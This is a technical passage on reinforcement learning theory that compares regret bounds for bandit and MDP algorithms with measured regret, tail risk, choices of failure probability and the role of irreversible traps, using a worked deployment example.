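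The regret bound, of order H²√(SAT), is vacuous for the owner. Even if T counts the 10,000 episodes rather than the million steps, the formula gives 20 million, but the agent can lose at most one million.

The algorithm's confidence intervals show why, and they have no hidden constants. UBEV keeps separate records for each pair at each of the 100 steps of an episode, which makes 40,000 records. A million decisions give each record 25 observations on average. The interval around an estimated reward then extends about 0.87 on either side, on a scale from 0 to 1, so after a year the algorithm can still rule out very little.

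### Learning in a simulator first

Some proofs give much smaller numbers because the learner doesn't have to explore. It has a simulator, called a generative model, in which it can try any action in any state as often as it likes before returning a finished policy. *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL* (Kalyanakrishnan, Shah and Guguloth, 2025) studies the simplest way to use such data, which is to estimate the world's probabilities and act as if the estimates were exact.

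In 2013 Azar and others proved a lower bound for this setting of order SAH³/ε², times a logarithmic factor. In 2020 Agarwal and others showed that certainty equivalence matches this bound for any ε up to √H. In the example √H is 10, so the result just covers the owner's margin of 10. The bound gives 4 million simulated steps before constants and logarithms, or 10,000 per state-action pair.

The bound that Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues add covers every ε and has a simpler proof. Apart from logarithms in H and 1/ε, it is of order

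(SAH³/ε²) × (ln(1/δ) + SAε)

They show that it matches the lower bound when δ is small. In the example, SAε is 4,000 and ln(1/δ) is about 3 for a 5% chance of failure, so the bound is about 16 billion samples. For ln(1/δ) to reach 4,000, δ would have to be around 10^−1,737. The improvement applies only at failure probabilities far smaller than any an owner would consider, so the 2020 result is more useful here.

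An owner with an accurate simulator could do the learning before the run, since millions of simulated steps can take little compute and mistakes in a simulator do no real-world harm. The deployed policy would probably be within the margin from the start, though it may still lose about 0.1 per step. The proofs assume that the simulator draws next states with exactly the real probabilities, which someone would have to check separately. The bounds do not apply to an agent that learns during the run, because it can revisit a state only by finding its way back to it.

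## Comparing a regret bound with measured regret

A regret bound may be vacuous because the environment is hard or because the proof is loose. The bound alone doesn't show which, so it helps to measure the algorithm's regret. For bandits, bounds and measured regret are close enough to compare usefully, but for a Markov decision process with only five states, they can differ by a factor of more than 100,000.

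### Two machines, a million plays

For the slot machines that pay out 50% and 60% of the time, UCB1's regret bound over a million plays was about 1,106, and the worst possible loss was 100,000. Lai and Robbins's asymptotic formula for the best achievable regret gives about 68. As Auer and colleagues present it, the worse machine gets about ln T / D plays, where T is the total number of plays. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence an average play of the worse machine gives that it does not pay out 60% of the time. Here D is 0.0204, so the worse machine gets about 677 plays, and each returns 0.1 less on average than a play of the better machine.

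The bound is 16 times the asymptotic value. This ratio comes from two factors of four:

1. UCB1 stops favouring the worse machine roughly when that machine's bonus no longer makes up for the gap of 0.1. If both averages sit at their true rates, this takes about 2,500 plays of the worse machine, a loss of about 250. The proof has to allow for unlucky averages, so it waits until the bonus is half the gap. Halving a bonus takes four times as many plays.
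2. UCB1's bonus is about twice as wide as it needs to be. Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025), in *Position*, recount that Bubeck proved a regret bound in 2010 for any bonus of the form √(α ln t / s) with α above 1/2. UCB1 uses α = 2. With α close to 1/2, the same rough calculation gives a loss of under 70.

The first factor is slack in the analysis and doesn't affect the player's reward, while the second is unnecessary exploration, which reduces it. Drago and colleagues consider the second far more serious because a better proof cannot recover lost reward.

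Auer and colleagues simulated a case close to this one, with machines that pay out 55% and 45% of the time, over 100,000 plays and 100 runs. For this gap and run length, the UCB1 bound is about 922 and the asymptotic value about 57. They plotted three other policies instead of plain UCB1, including a variant called UCB1-TUNED that had done substantially better than UCB1 in almost every experiment. Its bonus is at most √(ln t / (4s)), which corresponds to α = 1/4, outside the range of Bubeck's theorem. They could not prove a regret bound for it.

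The policy that usually did best in these experiments explores at random with a probability that shrinks over time. But Auer and colleagues searched for a good exploration rate separately for each set of machines, and performance dropped quickly when the rate moved away from that value. An owner with a single run cannot search this way. The theorem for this policy also requires a known lower limit on the gap, and it gives a simple bound only when the policy explores a lot. With a known gap of 0.1 and the exploration constant set to 5, the policy plays entirely at random for the first 1,000 plays. Over a million plays, random exploration alone then adds about 400 to the regret.

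Drago and colleagues simulated plain UCB1 on ten machines for 100,000 plays, and its average regret over 50 runs stayed below about 800. They don't give the payout rates, so nobody can calculate the exact bound for their machines. But if one machine is better than the other nine, the UCB1 formula gives a bound of at least 867, whatever the gaps between the payout rates. In that case the measured regret is below the bound, as it should be, and the bound at least has a sensible size.

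### The shape of regret

The asymptotic value of 68 invites a different mistake, which is to treat it as the least that a player can lose. After 100 plays, the same formula gives 226 plays of the worse machine, more than the player has made in total. Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2018), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, describe three phases that explain why the formula fails early on:

- In the linear phase, the player has too little evidence to tell the machines apart and plays them all about equally often. Regret grows in proportion to the number of plays.
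- In the transition phase, the differences begin to show.
- In the logarithmic phase, the player already knows the machines' rates with high confidence, and further tests only confirm which one is best.

Garivier and colleagues warn that the last phase may be out of reach in applications, especially when there are many machines.

The proof of the linear phase compares the real machines with an altered set, in which one inferior machine pays slightly more than the best. It considers only strategies that give the best machine, whichever machine that is, at least an equal share of the expected plays, as picking at random would. This excludes a player who always uses the first machine and is lucky when it happens to be the best. In the altered set, the strategy must therefore give the improved machine at least an equal share. For a while, the rewards look much the same in both sets, so the strategy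 has to treat that machine in much the same way in the real one. The theorem shows that for the first 1/(8D) plays, every inferior machine gets at least half of an equal share on average.

With win rates of 50% and 60%, this guarantees linear regret for only about the first six plays. With rates of 50% and 50.1%, the linear phase lasts for about 62,500 plays, and the worse machine gets at least a quarter of them. In the second case, the Lai-Robbins formula gives a regret of about 6,900 after a million plays, which is impossible because always choosing the worse machine would give a regret of only 1,000. The formula's value is possible only after about eight million plays.

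More machines lengthen the linear phase. Suppose one machine out of 1,000 pays out 51% of the time and the rest 50%. A second theorem from Garivier and colleagues implies that, for about the first 156,000 plays, a typical inferior machine gets on average at least half as many plays as the best one. During this phase, which takes up nearly a sixth of the million-play run, the player loses almost the full gap of 0.01 per play on average.

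They also measured this effect by simulating Thompson sampling on six machines that paid out between 0.5% and 5% of the time, averaging the results of 500 runs. Regret rose almost linearly at first, then stayed well below the Lai-Robbins curve, which for these machines gives about 225 at a million plays. The curve is a lower bound only in the limit of large T, the number of plays. The correction to it is negative and grows like ln(ln T). At a million plays, ln(ln T) is 2.6 and ln T is only 13.8, so the correction can be a large part of the total.

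A lower bound that holds at every T cannot be stated for one particular set of machines. Garivier and colleagues rederive a known result that, for any strategy and any number of plays T, there is a set of K machines on which the expected regret is at least √(KT)/20 (or T/20, if that is smaller). For two machines and a million plays, this is about 71. UCB1 guarantees a regret of at most about 10,500 for every pair of machines. The worst-case regret of the best possible strategy lies between these figures, and the gap comes entirely from constants and a logarithm.

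### Five states and a bound of four billion

The same constants are a much bigger problem in MDPs. Drago and colleagues studied UCBVI, an algorithm that Azar, Osband and Munos introduced in 2017 for agents that act in episodes of H steps. Before each episode, the agent estimates the next-state probabilities from its records. It then plans backwards from the last step, adding a bonus to the value of each state-action pair. The bonus shrinks as the agent tries the pair more often.

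For S states, A actions and T steps in total, no algorithm can guarantee regret of a smaller order than √(HSAT). UCBVI matches this order once T is large enough. Researchers therefore usually call the problem closed, apart from constants and logarithms. Drago and colleagues dispute this. They went through the original proof and tightened its constants, and their version of the theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

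Regret(T) ≤ 24e L √(HSAT) + 616e H²S²A L² + 4e √(H²TL), where L = ln(5HSAT/δ)

One of their test environments is RiverSwim, in which a swimmer can push on against the current or turn back. The best policy is to keep swimming, but its advantage over turning back at the start is only about 0.1. Their version has 5 states, 2 actions and 10-step episodes, and they ran it for 100,000 episodes. That makes a million steps, the same as in the owner's run. With δ = 5%, L is about 23, and the formula gives:

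| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| √(HSAT), without constants or logarithms | 10,000 |
| First term | 15 million |
| Second term | 4.44 billion |
| Third term | 0.5 million |
| Largest possible regret | 1 million |

The bound would be 1% of the largest possible regret if judged by its order alone, but the full bound is more than 4,000 times that maximum. It falls below the maximum only after about 11 billion steps, or 11,000 years at the owner's rate. It guarantees average regret below 1% per step only after about nine trillion steps.

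The second term is called "lower-order" because it grows only with the square of a logarithm, while the first grows with √T. Drago and colleagues, among others, report that the bound has order √(HSAT) once T reaches H³S³A, if SA is at least H. For RiverSwim, both conditions hold after 250,000 steps. But with the constants included, the second term stays larger than the first until about 200 billion steps. Until then the bound barely depends on T, so "order √T" does not describe its growth.

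Averaged over four runs, every curve of measured regret was still below about 25,000 after 100,000 episodes, so the bound is more than 170,000 times the measured regret in this environment. The curve for the original UCBVI clearly flattened, and the version with tighter constants had about half the regret. Regret was low partly because a swimmer who makes the wrong choice at the start gives up little reward. A measured regret of 2% of the theoretical maximum might therefore still be a poor result on RiverSwim.

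MVP did badly on RiverSwim, where its regret grew linearly for the whole run. By the usual standard it is the better algorithm, because Zhang and others had shown that it matches the order √(HSAT) for every T, not only for large T.

Part of the explanation is that MVP discards data it has already collected, which simplifies the proof. Another part is its bonus, which in the version Drago and colleagues tested multiplies the main term by 460/9, or about 51, compared with 2 in the refined UCBVI. If the value of the next state has a standard deviation of 1 and the failure probability is 5%, MVP's bonus falls to 0.1 after about 780,000 tries of a state-action pair. The refined UCBVI bonus takes about 88,000, including a term that MVP's bonus lacks. An agent whose optimism exceeds the gap between two actions may keep trying the worse one, and this run has only a million steps for all ten state-action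 pairs.

Drago and colleagues also generated random environments with 3 states and 3 actions. In these, the regret curves of MVP and a simpler version of UCBVI began to flatten only in runs of a million episodes. Across these tests, the refined constants cut measured regret by an average factor of 1.87 compared with the original UCBVI. The main term of the bound improved by a factor of only 5/4, so the measured benefit was larger than the bounds alone would suggest.

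### Predicting which environments are hard

A bound that is far too high could still be useful if it were higher for harder problems. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, tested this on a larger scale than earlier work had attempted. Their dataset, BRIDGE, contains 155 environments from common benchmarks: 67 based on Atari games, 55 based on levels of the Procgen games and 33 small grid worlds. All are deterministic, with episodes of 10 to 200 steps. For each environment, a program listed every reachable state, up to tens of millions, with its rewards and transitions, so the researchers could calculate bounds specific to that environment and find its optimal policy.

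They then trained PPO and DQN, two standard algorithms that use neural networks and explore largely at random, for five million steps in each environment. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 environments and DQN in 117. For these, they compared the number of steps the algorithm needed with the number each bound gave. The rank correlation is 1 if a bound orders the environments by difficulty exactly as the algorithm does, and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median ratio shows how many times too high or too low a typical bound is.

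The new measure in the study is one that Laidlaw and colleagues call the "effective horizon". It has nothing to do with 1/(1 − γ), so "lookahead horizon" is a less confusing name. It comes from a simple planning algorithm:

1. Try every possible sequence of the next k actions.
2. After each sequence, act at random until the episode ends, and repeat this m times.
3. Take the first action of the sequence with the best average result, then move on to the next step.

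With A actions and episodes of T steps, this takes T² × A^k × m steps. The lookahead horizon is k + log_A(m) for the k and m that need the fewest steps to give an even chance of finding the optimal policy, so the number of steps needed is T² × A^(lookahead horizon). The lookahead horizon is close to 1 if every right action earns a reward immediately, and about as long as the episode if only one exact sequence of actions earns any reward.

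| Bound | PPO: rank correlation | PPO: median ratio | DQN: rank correlation | DQN: median ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try every action sequence | 0.24 | 7.2 × 10^10 | 0.15 | 5.5 × 10^10 |
| Visit every state-action pair by random play | 0.35 | 6.3 × 10^6 | 0.27 | 3.9 × 10^6 |
| Plan a fixed number of steps ahead, ignoring later rewards | 0.69 | 1.1 × 10^5 | 0.58 | 8.0 × 10^4 |
| Explore optimistically (S × A × T) | 0.26 | 20 | 0.31 | 31 |
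| Lookahead horizon | 0.81 | 31 | 0.74 | 67 |
| Measured steps of the other algorithm | 0.77 | 2.3 | 0.77 | 2.3 |

The bound for optimistic exploration algorithms such as R-MAX is typically within a factor of 20 or 30 of the measured value. But it hardly predicts which environments are hard, because it grows with the number of states, and PPO and DQN often succeed without visiting most of them. The lookahead horizon ranks the environments by difficulty about as well as one algorithm's results predict the ranking for the other. It also correctly predicts in 86% of cases whether PPO will succeed within five million steps. The first bound in the table is right in 63% of cases, only slightly more than the 61% from always predicting success.

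The lookahead horizon works because of a property that Laidlaw and colleagues did not expect. In 104 of the 155 environments, an agent can act optimally by always taking the action that would be best if all its later actions were random. PPO solved 80 of these 104 environments and only 15 of the other 51. Many benchmarks are apparently much easier than the worst case for their size.

Trying every action sequence for the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway would take about 10^25 steps. The lookahead horizon there is at most 10.2, which lowers that figure to about 180 million, but PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million. So even the best measure in the study can be over a hundred times too high.

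The lookahead horizon has a more mixed record of predicting the effects of changes to an environment than Laidlaw and colleagues suggest. They added intermediate rewards to the grid worlds, which often speeds up learning, and checked whether the bounds predicted the speed-up. For PPO, the lookahead horizon's predictions had a correlation of 0.48 with the measured changes and were typically off by a factor of 2.4. Bounds that ignore rewards predict no change, but they were off by a factor of only 1.3. For DQN, the lookahead horizon's predictions had a correlation of 0.35, compared with 0.70 for the bound that ignores distant rewards.

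The bounds in these rows cover algorithms other than PPO and DQN, and the correlations suggest, but don't prove, that PPO and DQN succeed for similar reasons. An owner would also need a complete table of the environment's states, rewards and transitions to calculate the lookahead horizon before deployment. Anyone who has that table can compute the optimal policy directly, without a learning agent.

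Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, extended the work to random environments. They changed the same 155 environments so that the previous action has a 25% chance of repeating at each step. In more than half of the new versions, choosing each action as if all later actions will be random still earns at least 95% of the best possible return. Their new algorithm, SQIRL, explores at random. Because an agent may now never see the same state twice, SQIRL trains a neural network to estimate the value of each action across similar states.

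PPO solved 96 of the environments, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and the original planning algorithm 26. SQIRL never succeeded where both PPO and DQN failed. The number of steps SQIRL needed had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the number PPO needed, compared with 0.48 between PPO and DQN. This is weaker evidence about bounds than the first study's, because it compares measured results with each other. The researchers also tuned SQIRL separately for each environment, and they present it as a tool for understanding other algorithms, not for practical use. SQIRL has a proven sample-complexity bound, but the bound's constant is unstated.

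### What a loose bound is still worth

Drago and colleagues agree with Strehl and colleagues that worst-case bounds are often too conservative for practice. If a bound lies above measured regret but below the largest possible loss, the need to cover the worst case is a fair defence of it. UCB1's bound of 10,500 for any pair of machines is of this type, and an owner can rely on it. The worst case does not explain the bound of 4.4 billion for RiverSwim. No environment can make an agent lose more than one million units in a million steps, so nearly all of the bound's size must come from the proof.

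Theorists also use bounds to rank algorithms, with mixed results. A simpler version of UCBVI has regret of order H√(SAT), which is worse than the refined version's √(HSAT) when episodes are long. The simpler version does have higher regret in the experiments, but the order of MVP's bound doesn't predict that MVP also does badly. Including the constants can reverse a correct ranking. With 3 states, 3 actions, 10-step episodes and a million steps, the bound is about 29 million for the simpler version and about 2.4 billion for the refined one, which has far lower measured regret. An owner choosing between two algorithms with vacuous bounds should ignore the bounds and test both on environments like the real one.

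The argument that bounds guide algorithm design has better support. Drago and colleagues found their narrower bonuses by working through the proof, and the agent lost less as a result. They give a similar example from linear bandits, where the reward depends on a hidden list of weights. A better confidence set improved the regret bound only by a logarithmic factor but improved measured performance far more. They also partly defend MVP's inventors, since a proof may introduce mathematical tools that are useful elsewhere. None of this gives the owner a limit on losses, but it is a reason to expect a carefully analyzed algorithm to explore sensibly.

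A formula with explicit constants also shows how small a problem must be for the guarantee to be useful. For K machines, whatever their rates, UCB1's theorem limits expected regret to about √(8(K − 1)T ln T). Over a million plays this is about 32,000 for ten machines and 105,000 for a hundred, or 3% and 10% of the maximum. The theorem therefore gives a useful limit if the owner can reduce the agent's task to choosing among ten fixed options whose results don't affect later decisions. But if the task needs even five states and ten-step episodes, the UCBVI theorem gives no useful limit within the run.

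Even when a regret bound is vacuous, the owner can use its proof to calculate a useful limit on regret during the run. With probability at least 1 − δ, UCBVI's optimistic estimate of an episode's value is never below the best policy's value. The owner can subtract the reward the agent earned from this estimate, add up the differences over all episodes, and add an allowance for luck in the rewards to get an upper limit on regret so far. For 100,000 episodes of ten steps, an allowance of about 3,900 is enough with 95% probability. Since the estimate never exceeds 10 per episode, this limit cannot run into billions, and it tightens as the agent's bonuses shrink. The owner can only calculate it while the agent is running, so it cannot support a decision about whether to deploy.

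## Checking what an average over runs says about one run

The bandit bounds so far mostly limit expected regret, and the measured curves were averages over 4 to 500 runs. The owner in the test case gets a single run, which could be disastrous even if average regret is low.

### Averages over luck and averages over worlds

Expected regret averages over luck in one world, and Markov's inequality converts this average into a limit for a single run:

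Chance of losing at least x ≤ expected regret / x

With machines that pay out 60% and 50% of the time, UCB1's bound on average regret over a million plays was 1,106. If 3% of runs had regret of 50,000 or more, those runs alone would add at least 1,500 to the average, which is more than the bound allows. Dividing the bound by 50,000 shows that the chance of regret that large is at most 2.2%. By the same calculation, the chance of the full 100,000, the regret from playing the worse machine every time, is at most 1.1%.

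The inequality applies only to a loss that is never negative, so regret here means the gap between the machines' average payouts times the number of plays on the worse one. This leaves out luck in the payouts, which matters little over a million plays. A player who always used the better machine would fall more than 2,000 short of the expected total in at most about one in 3,000 runs.

Bayesian regret also averages over worlds, weighted by a prior. Suppose an agent must walk through one of two doors, which lock behind it. The prior gives probability 0.999 to a world where the left door leads to a reward of 1 per step and the right door to nothing, and 0.001 to a world where the doors are swapped. Going left gives a Bayesian regret of 1,000 over a million steps, and no other policy has a lower one. But in the second world, an agent that goes left has a regret of one million in every run.

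Markov's inequality applies here too, and it limits the chance of total loss to 0.001. That chance assumes the world is drawn from the prior. Since nobody actually draws a world this way, the figure is only as reliable as the designer's reasons for the prior's weights.

### How a few unlucky plays ruin a run

UCB1's bound limits the chance to 2.2%, but the true chance could be far lower. In *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, Fan and Glynn (2021) worked out how fast the chance falls as the loss grows for "optimized" algorithms, those whose expected regret matches the Lai-Robbins formula exactly in the long run. For many kinds of payout, including normally distributed ones, the chance of losing more than x is roughly 1/x, for x up to a size proportional to the length of the run. Markov's inequality is then close to the true chance. An algorithm with expected regret of order ln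 T can't have a much heavier tail.

The disastrous runs happen when the algorithm underrates the best machine. KL-UCB, an optimized relative of UCB1, shows how this happens with the 60% and 50% machines. It scores each machine by the highest payout rate that is plausible given its record. At play t, a machine that has failed in all n of its tries gets a score of roughly the payout rate at which n straight failures would have probability 1/t.

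1. Suppose the better machine fails on its first few tries. Its score drops below 50%, and the player switches to the other machine.
2. The score creeps up as t grows, and passes 50% when t reaches about 2^n. The player then tries the machine again.
3. If that try fails too, the next one comes after about twice as many plays.

Twenty failures are therefore enough to keep the player on the worse machine for almost the whole run. Their probability is 0.4^20, or about one in 91 million. Overrating the worse machine could cause the same loss, but this is far less likely, because that machine would have to keep paying above its true rate over hundreds of thousands of plays. Fan and Glynn proved that in runs with large regret, the average payout of the worse machine is almost always close to its true rate.

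Win-or-lose payouts have a thinner tail than 1/x, because twenty plays can produce at most twenty failures. Normally distributed payouts can be arbitrarily bad, and with them the chance of using the worse machine for most of a million plays is about one in a million. These estimates hold only on a logarithmic scale, so the real chance could differ by a sizeable factor. In *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, Panda and Agrawal (2026) extended the analysis to much broader families of payouts and found that the condition behind the 1/x tail fails for the family of all payouts within a fixed range. They also note that a bad run in a clinical trial may expose many patients to the inferior treatment.

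### When the assumptions about payouts are slightly wrong

An owner might accept a risk of one in a million. But that figure assumes that the algorithm's model of the payouts is right. Take normally distributed payouts with a gap of 0.1 between the machines, and an algorithm designed for independent payouts with a given variance. Fan and Glynn showed that the chance of spending most of the run on the worse machine then falls like T^(−k), where k depends on the error in the model:

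| Actual payouts | k | Rough chance at a million plays |
|---|---|---|
| As the algorithm assumes | 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Twice the assumed variance | 1/2 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Four times the assumed variance | 1/4 | 1 in 32 |
| Right variance, but each payout carries over half of the previous payout's deviation from the mean | 1/3 | 1 in 100 |

(For the last row they proved only that k is at most 1/3, though their simulations suggest that it is exact.)

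If the assumed variance is 1, the Lai-Robbins formula gives an expected regret of about 276. If the variance is four times that, the bad runs alone add roughly 3,000.

Streaks have the same effect on win-or-lose machines. Suppose one machine pays out 70% of the time and the better one averages 80%, but the better one pays out 87.5% of the time after a win and 50% after a loss. These streaks lower the value of k for KL-UCB from 1.34 to 0.58, which raises the rough chance of a ruinous run from one in 110 million to one in 3,000. Streaks like these seem likely in practice, for instance when a server stays slow for an hour or a customer stays annoyed.

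Fan and Glynn's remedy is to explore more. If the algorithm multiplies its exploration by 1 + b, the chance of a large loss x falls at least as fast as x^−(1+b). Expected regret also rises by a factor of 1 + b, and they proved that no algorithm can get this protection with a smaller increase. With b = 1, expected regret in the example doubles to about 550, but the algorithm keeps logarithmic regret even if the variance is twice what its designers assumed.

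This partly justifies wide bonuses like UCB1's, which Drago and colleagues criticised as unnecessary exploration. For payouts between 0 and 1, UCB1's bonus corresponds to 1 + b = 4, so the chance of a ruinous run falls at least as fast as T^−4. Halving the bonus brings 1 + b down to about 1 and removes this protection. The extra exploration therefore loses reward but makes ruinous runs less likely, although an average measured over 50 or 100 runs would hardly ever show this benefit.

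### Paying for a thinner tail

*A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-tailed Risk* (Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, 2022) calls a policy light-tailed if the probability of losing a fixed share of the possible reward falls exponentially in some power of T, so even a T^−4 tail counts as heavy. It proves that a policy cannot be light-tailed if it is "consistent", meaning that its expected regret in every fixed world grows more slowly than any power of T. UCB1 and Thompson sampling are both consistent, so neither is light-tailed. A light-tailed policy has to give up logarithmic regret in easy worlds, but its worst-case expected regret can still be of order √(T ln T).

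Their design changes only the bonus. For a machine with n plays, where σ measures the noise in the payouts and η is a tuning parameter:

- Standard bonus: σ√(η ln T / n)
- New bonus: σ√(ηT ln T) / n

The new bonus is larger by a factor of √(T/n), so the policy explores much more at first and then stops exploring faster. With payouts between 0 and 1 (σ = 1/2), η = 4 and a million plays, the bonus is about 3,717/n. A machine that never paid out would need more than 7,400 failures before its score fell below 50%, compared with a handful under KL-UCB, so early bad luck can no longer make the policy abandon the best machine.

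The theorem for this design has no hidden constants. For any two machines with payouts between 0 and 1, expected regret over a million plays is at most about 29,700, nearly three times UCB1's worst-case bound of 10,500. But the chance of regret reaching 50,000 is at most about one in 90,000, and the chance of it reaching 100,000 is below 10^−33. The formula gives no information about regret below about 36,000.

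The extra regret is larger when the machines are easy to tell apart. With the 60% and 50% machines, the policy keeps trying the worse one until its bonus shrinks to about the gap between them. This takes roughly 36,000 plays and adds about 3,600 in regret, compared with 250 for UCB1 by the same rough calculation. A smaller η reduces the regret. The tail stays exponential for any positive η, whereas with a standard bonus, too small an η can make regret grow almost linearly.

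Simchi-Levi and colleagues tested this with two machines that pay 0.2 and 0.8 on average, with normal noise, over 500 plays. The best possible expected reward is 400, and always using the worse machine earns 100. These are average rewards over 5,000 runs:

| Bonus | σ√η = 0.1 | σ√η = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard UCB | 349.7 | 390.2 |
| New UCB, adjusting the bonus to the current time | 391.7 | 359.6 |

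The version that uses a known run length averaged 393.3 at the 0.1 setting, so the best averages are about equal. The distributions differ, however. With the standard bonus, a cluster of runs ended near 100, especially at small settings. A run that stays on the worse machine loses 300, so the standard bonus's average shortfall of 50 at the 0.1 setting means that at most about one run in six did this. The new bonus almost eliminated these runs.

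With four machines and a setting of 0.8, the new design earned 309.7 on average in the experiment, against 369.3 for standard UCB, so it isn't better at every setting. An owner with one run can't compare settings afterwards, so the theorem's protection at every η matters more to them than the best simulated average.

How much regret must a policy accept to get a thin tail? In a follow-up, Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2023), in *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits*, answered this up to logarithmic factors. Suppose expected regret in each fixed world may grow like T^β, where β is at most 1/2, and worst-case regret like √T. The smallest achievable chance of a regret above x in a fixed world is then about

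- exp(−T^β) if the policy knows T in advance
- exp(−x^β) if it does not

At β = 0, the consistent case, neither expression shrinks exponentially. With β = 1/2 and x = 10,000, the exponents at a million plays are 1,000 and 100, before constants. The owner in the test case knows the length of the run and should choose a policy that uses that length.

Runs can still differ widely when regret has a thin tail. *Toward the Optimal Regret–Instability Trade-off in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Ye and Zhong, 2026) measures instability by the standard deviation of the number of times a policy plays a machine. It proves that worst-case regret times worst-case instability is at least of order T^1.5, unless the regret is very large. If regret is near its minimum of order √T, then in some world the number of plays on some machine must vary between runs by an amount proportional to T. When two machines are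 equally good, this variation doesn't reduce the reward, but it could matter to an owner who has to explain why one supplier got 900,000 orders and another 100,000. The paper's stabilised algorithm has a finite-time regret bound, but the bound is vacuous for two machines and a million plays.

### Choosing a failure probability

A high-probability bound applies to individual runs directly. For a failure probability δ that the designer picks, the usual bandit theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

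Regret(T) ≤ C × √(KT ln(T/δ))

where K is the number of machines and C is a constant. The probability refers to luck in one world, and the statement holds for every world in the class. Because δ appears only inside a logarithm, a much smaller failure probability costs little in the bound. At a million plays, going from 5% to one in a billion raises it by about 43%.

The algorithm's behaviour changes more than the bound does. The standard design includes δ in the bonus, σ√(η ln(1/δ)/n), so the designer has to choose δ before the run. The same change in δ makes the bonus 2.6 times as large, and the player tries a clearly worse machine about seven times as often.

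The theorem doesn't limit regret in the runs where the bound fails. If an algorithm's bound fails in at most 1% of runs, we can add a rule that in 4% of runs picks a machine at random and plays only that one, and the new algorithm will still satisfy the bound with δ = 5%. If an agent can lose one unit at every step, the failing 5% of runs can add 50,000 to its expected regret over a million steps. With δ at one in a million, they add at most 1, so designers often set δ based on the length of the run.

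Light-tailed policies don't require the owner to choose δ in advance. Simchi-Levi and colleagues showed that a single version of their policy satisfies a bound of order σ√(KT) × ln(T/δ)/√(ln T) for every δ at once, so the owner can bound the chance of a loss of any size. *Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives similar bounds for episodic MDPs, but they are less helpful. With 5 states, 2 actions, 10-step episodes and a smallest gap of 0.1 between the best action and the next, its bound on expected regret is at least 600,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, when the maximum possible regret is one million.

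A very small δ limits only the risk of bad luck when the theorem's assumptions hold. If there is a 1% chance that payouts come in streaks the designers did not allow for, that risk matters far more to the owner than whether δ is one in a million or one in a billion.

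## Checking whether mistakes can be undone

A slot-machine player can switch to the better machine on the next play, however badly the earlier plays went. Bandit bounds rely on this, and most bounds for larger environments rely on a similar assumption, which sometimes appears only in a definition or a symbol in the formula. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) observe that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that an agent can recover from any error. They add that a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving very well afterward.

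### Two buttons

Suppose the agent in the test case must begin by pressing one of two buttons. One gives a reward of 1 per step from then on, and the other permanently ends all reward. The left button gives the reward in world A, and the right button does in world B. Everything the agent can observe before pressing is the same in both worlds.

Only the probability p of pressing left matters, since later actions change nothing. Over T steps, the agent expects

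- p × T in world A
- (1 − p) × T in world B

Either p or 1 − p is at most 1/2, so in one of the worlds the agent expects to lose at least half of the available reward. This holds for every T and, with discounted reward, for every γ. Average regret therefore cannot go to zero in both worlds, and no finite-time bound that covers both can be below 500,000 for the million decisions. An agent that chooses by tossing a fair coin has an expected regret of 500,000 in each world, but in any single run it loses either all of the available reward or none of it.

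*Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) calls this example "Heaven and hell". A better algorithm would not help, because even an agent that knows everything about the problem except which button is which can do no better than T/2.

### How theorems exclude traps

To promise more than this, a theorem has to leave at least one of the two worlds out of its environment class. Most theorems do it through a general condition on how the world's states connect:

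| Term | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Episodic | The world returns to a starting state after every H steps |
| Ergodic | The agent gets from any state to any other, whatever policy it follows |
| Unichain | Each fixed policy settles into one set of states, wherever it starts |
| Communicating | For any two states, some policy leads from one to the other |
| Weakly communicating | As communicating, apart from extra states that the agent leaves for good whatever it does |
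| Recoverable | After any bad start, switching to the best policy loses an amount of future value that shrinks to zero over time |

The two-button worlds fail every condition in the table.

Some papers use "ergodic" for what the table calls communicating. The word has a different meaning in the tutorial *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026), where rewards are ergodic if the average over many runs equals the average along a single run. The coin-tossing agent's rewards are not ergodic in this sense, because they average 0.5 per step over many runs but either 0 or 1 along any single run.

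Resets are the easiest assumption to overlook because they are part of the setting. The UCBVI and UBEV theorems cover agents that return to a starting state after every episode. If the two buttons came back every ten steps, the agent would lose at most ten units while learning which one to press. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out that such settings give an agent no strong incentive to explore carefully, whereas a robot that drives off a real cliff may not survive to learn from the mistake.

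Leike and colleagues' regret result for Thompson sampling relies on recoverability. This condition is weaker than ergodicity because it requires only that the best policy can repair the damage from the agent's mistakes. They note that without it, worst-case regret in general environments grows in proportion to time, because the agent may fall into a trap.

### Diameter and bias span

The billion-step argument relied on D, the longest trip the agent might need between two states. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, named this quantity the diameter and proved a bound that contains it for an algorithm called UCRL2. With probability at least 1 − δ, for any starting state and any T above 1,

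Regret(T) ≤ 34 × D × S × √(A × T × ln(T/δ))

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. The benchmark is T times the best long-run average reward. D appears because a single exploratory action may land the agent in a bad part of the world, and getting back may take up to D steps. If there is a trap, D is infinite and the theorem gives no bound at any T.

The regret bound is weak for the owner even without traps. With 10 states, 5 actions, a diameter of 10 and δ = 5%, the bound is about 31 million after a million steps. It falls below the largest possible loss only after about 1.4 billion steps, or about 19 trillion if the diameter is 1,000.

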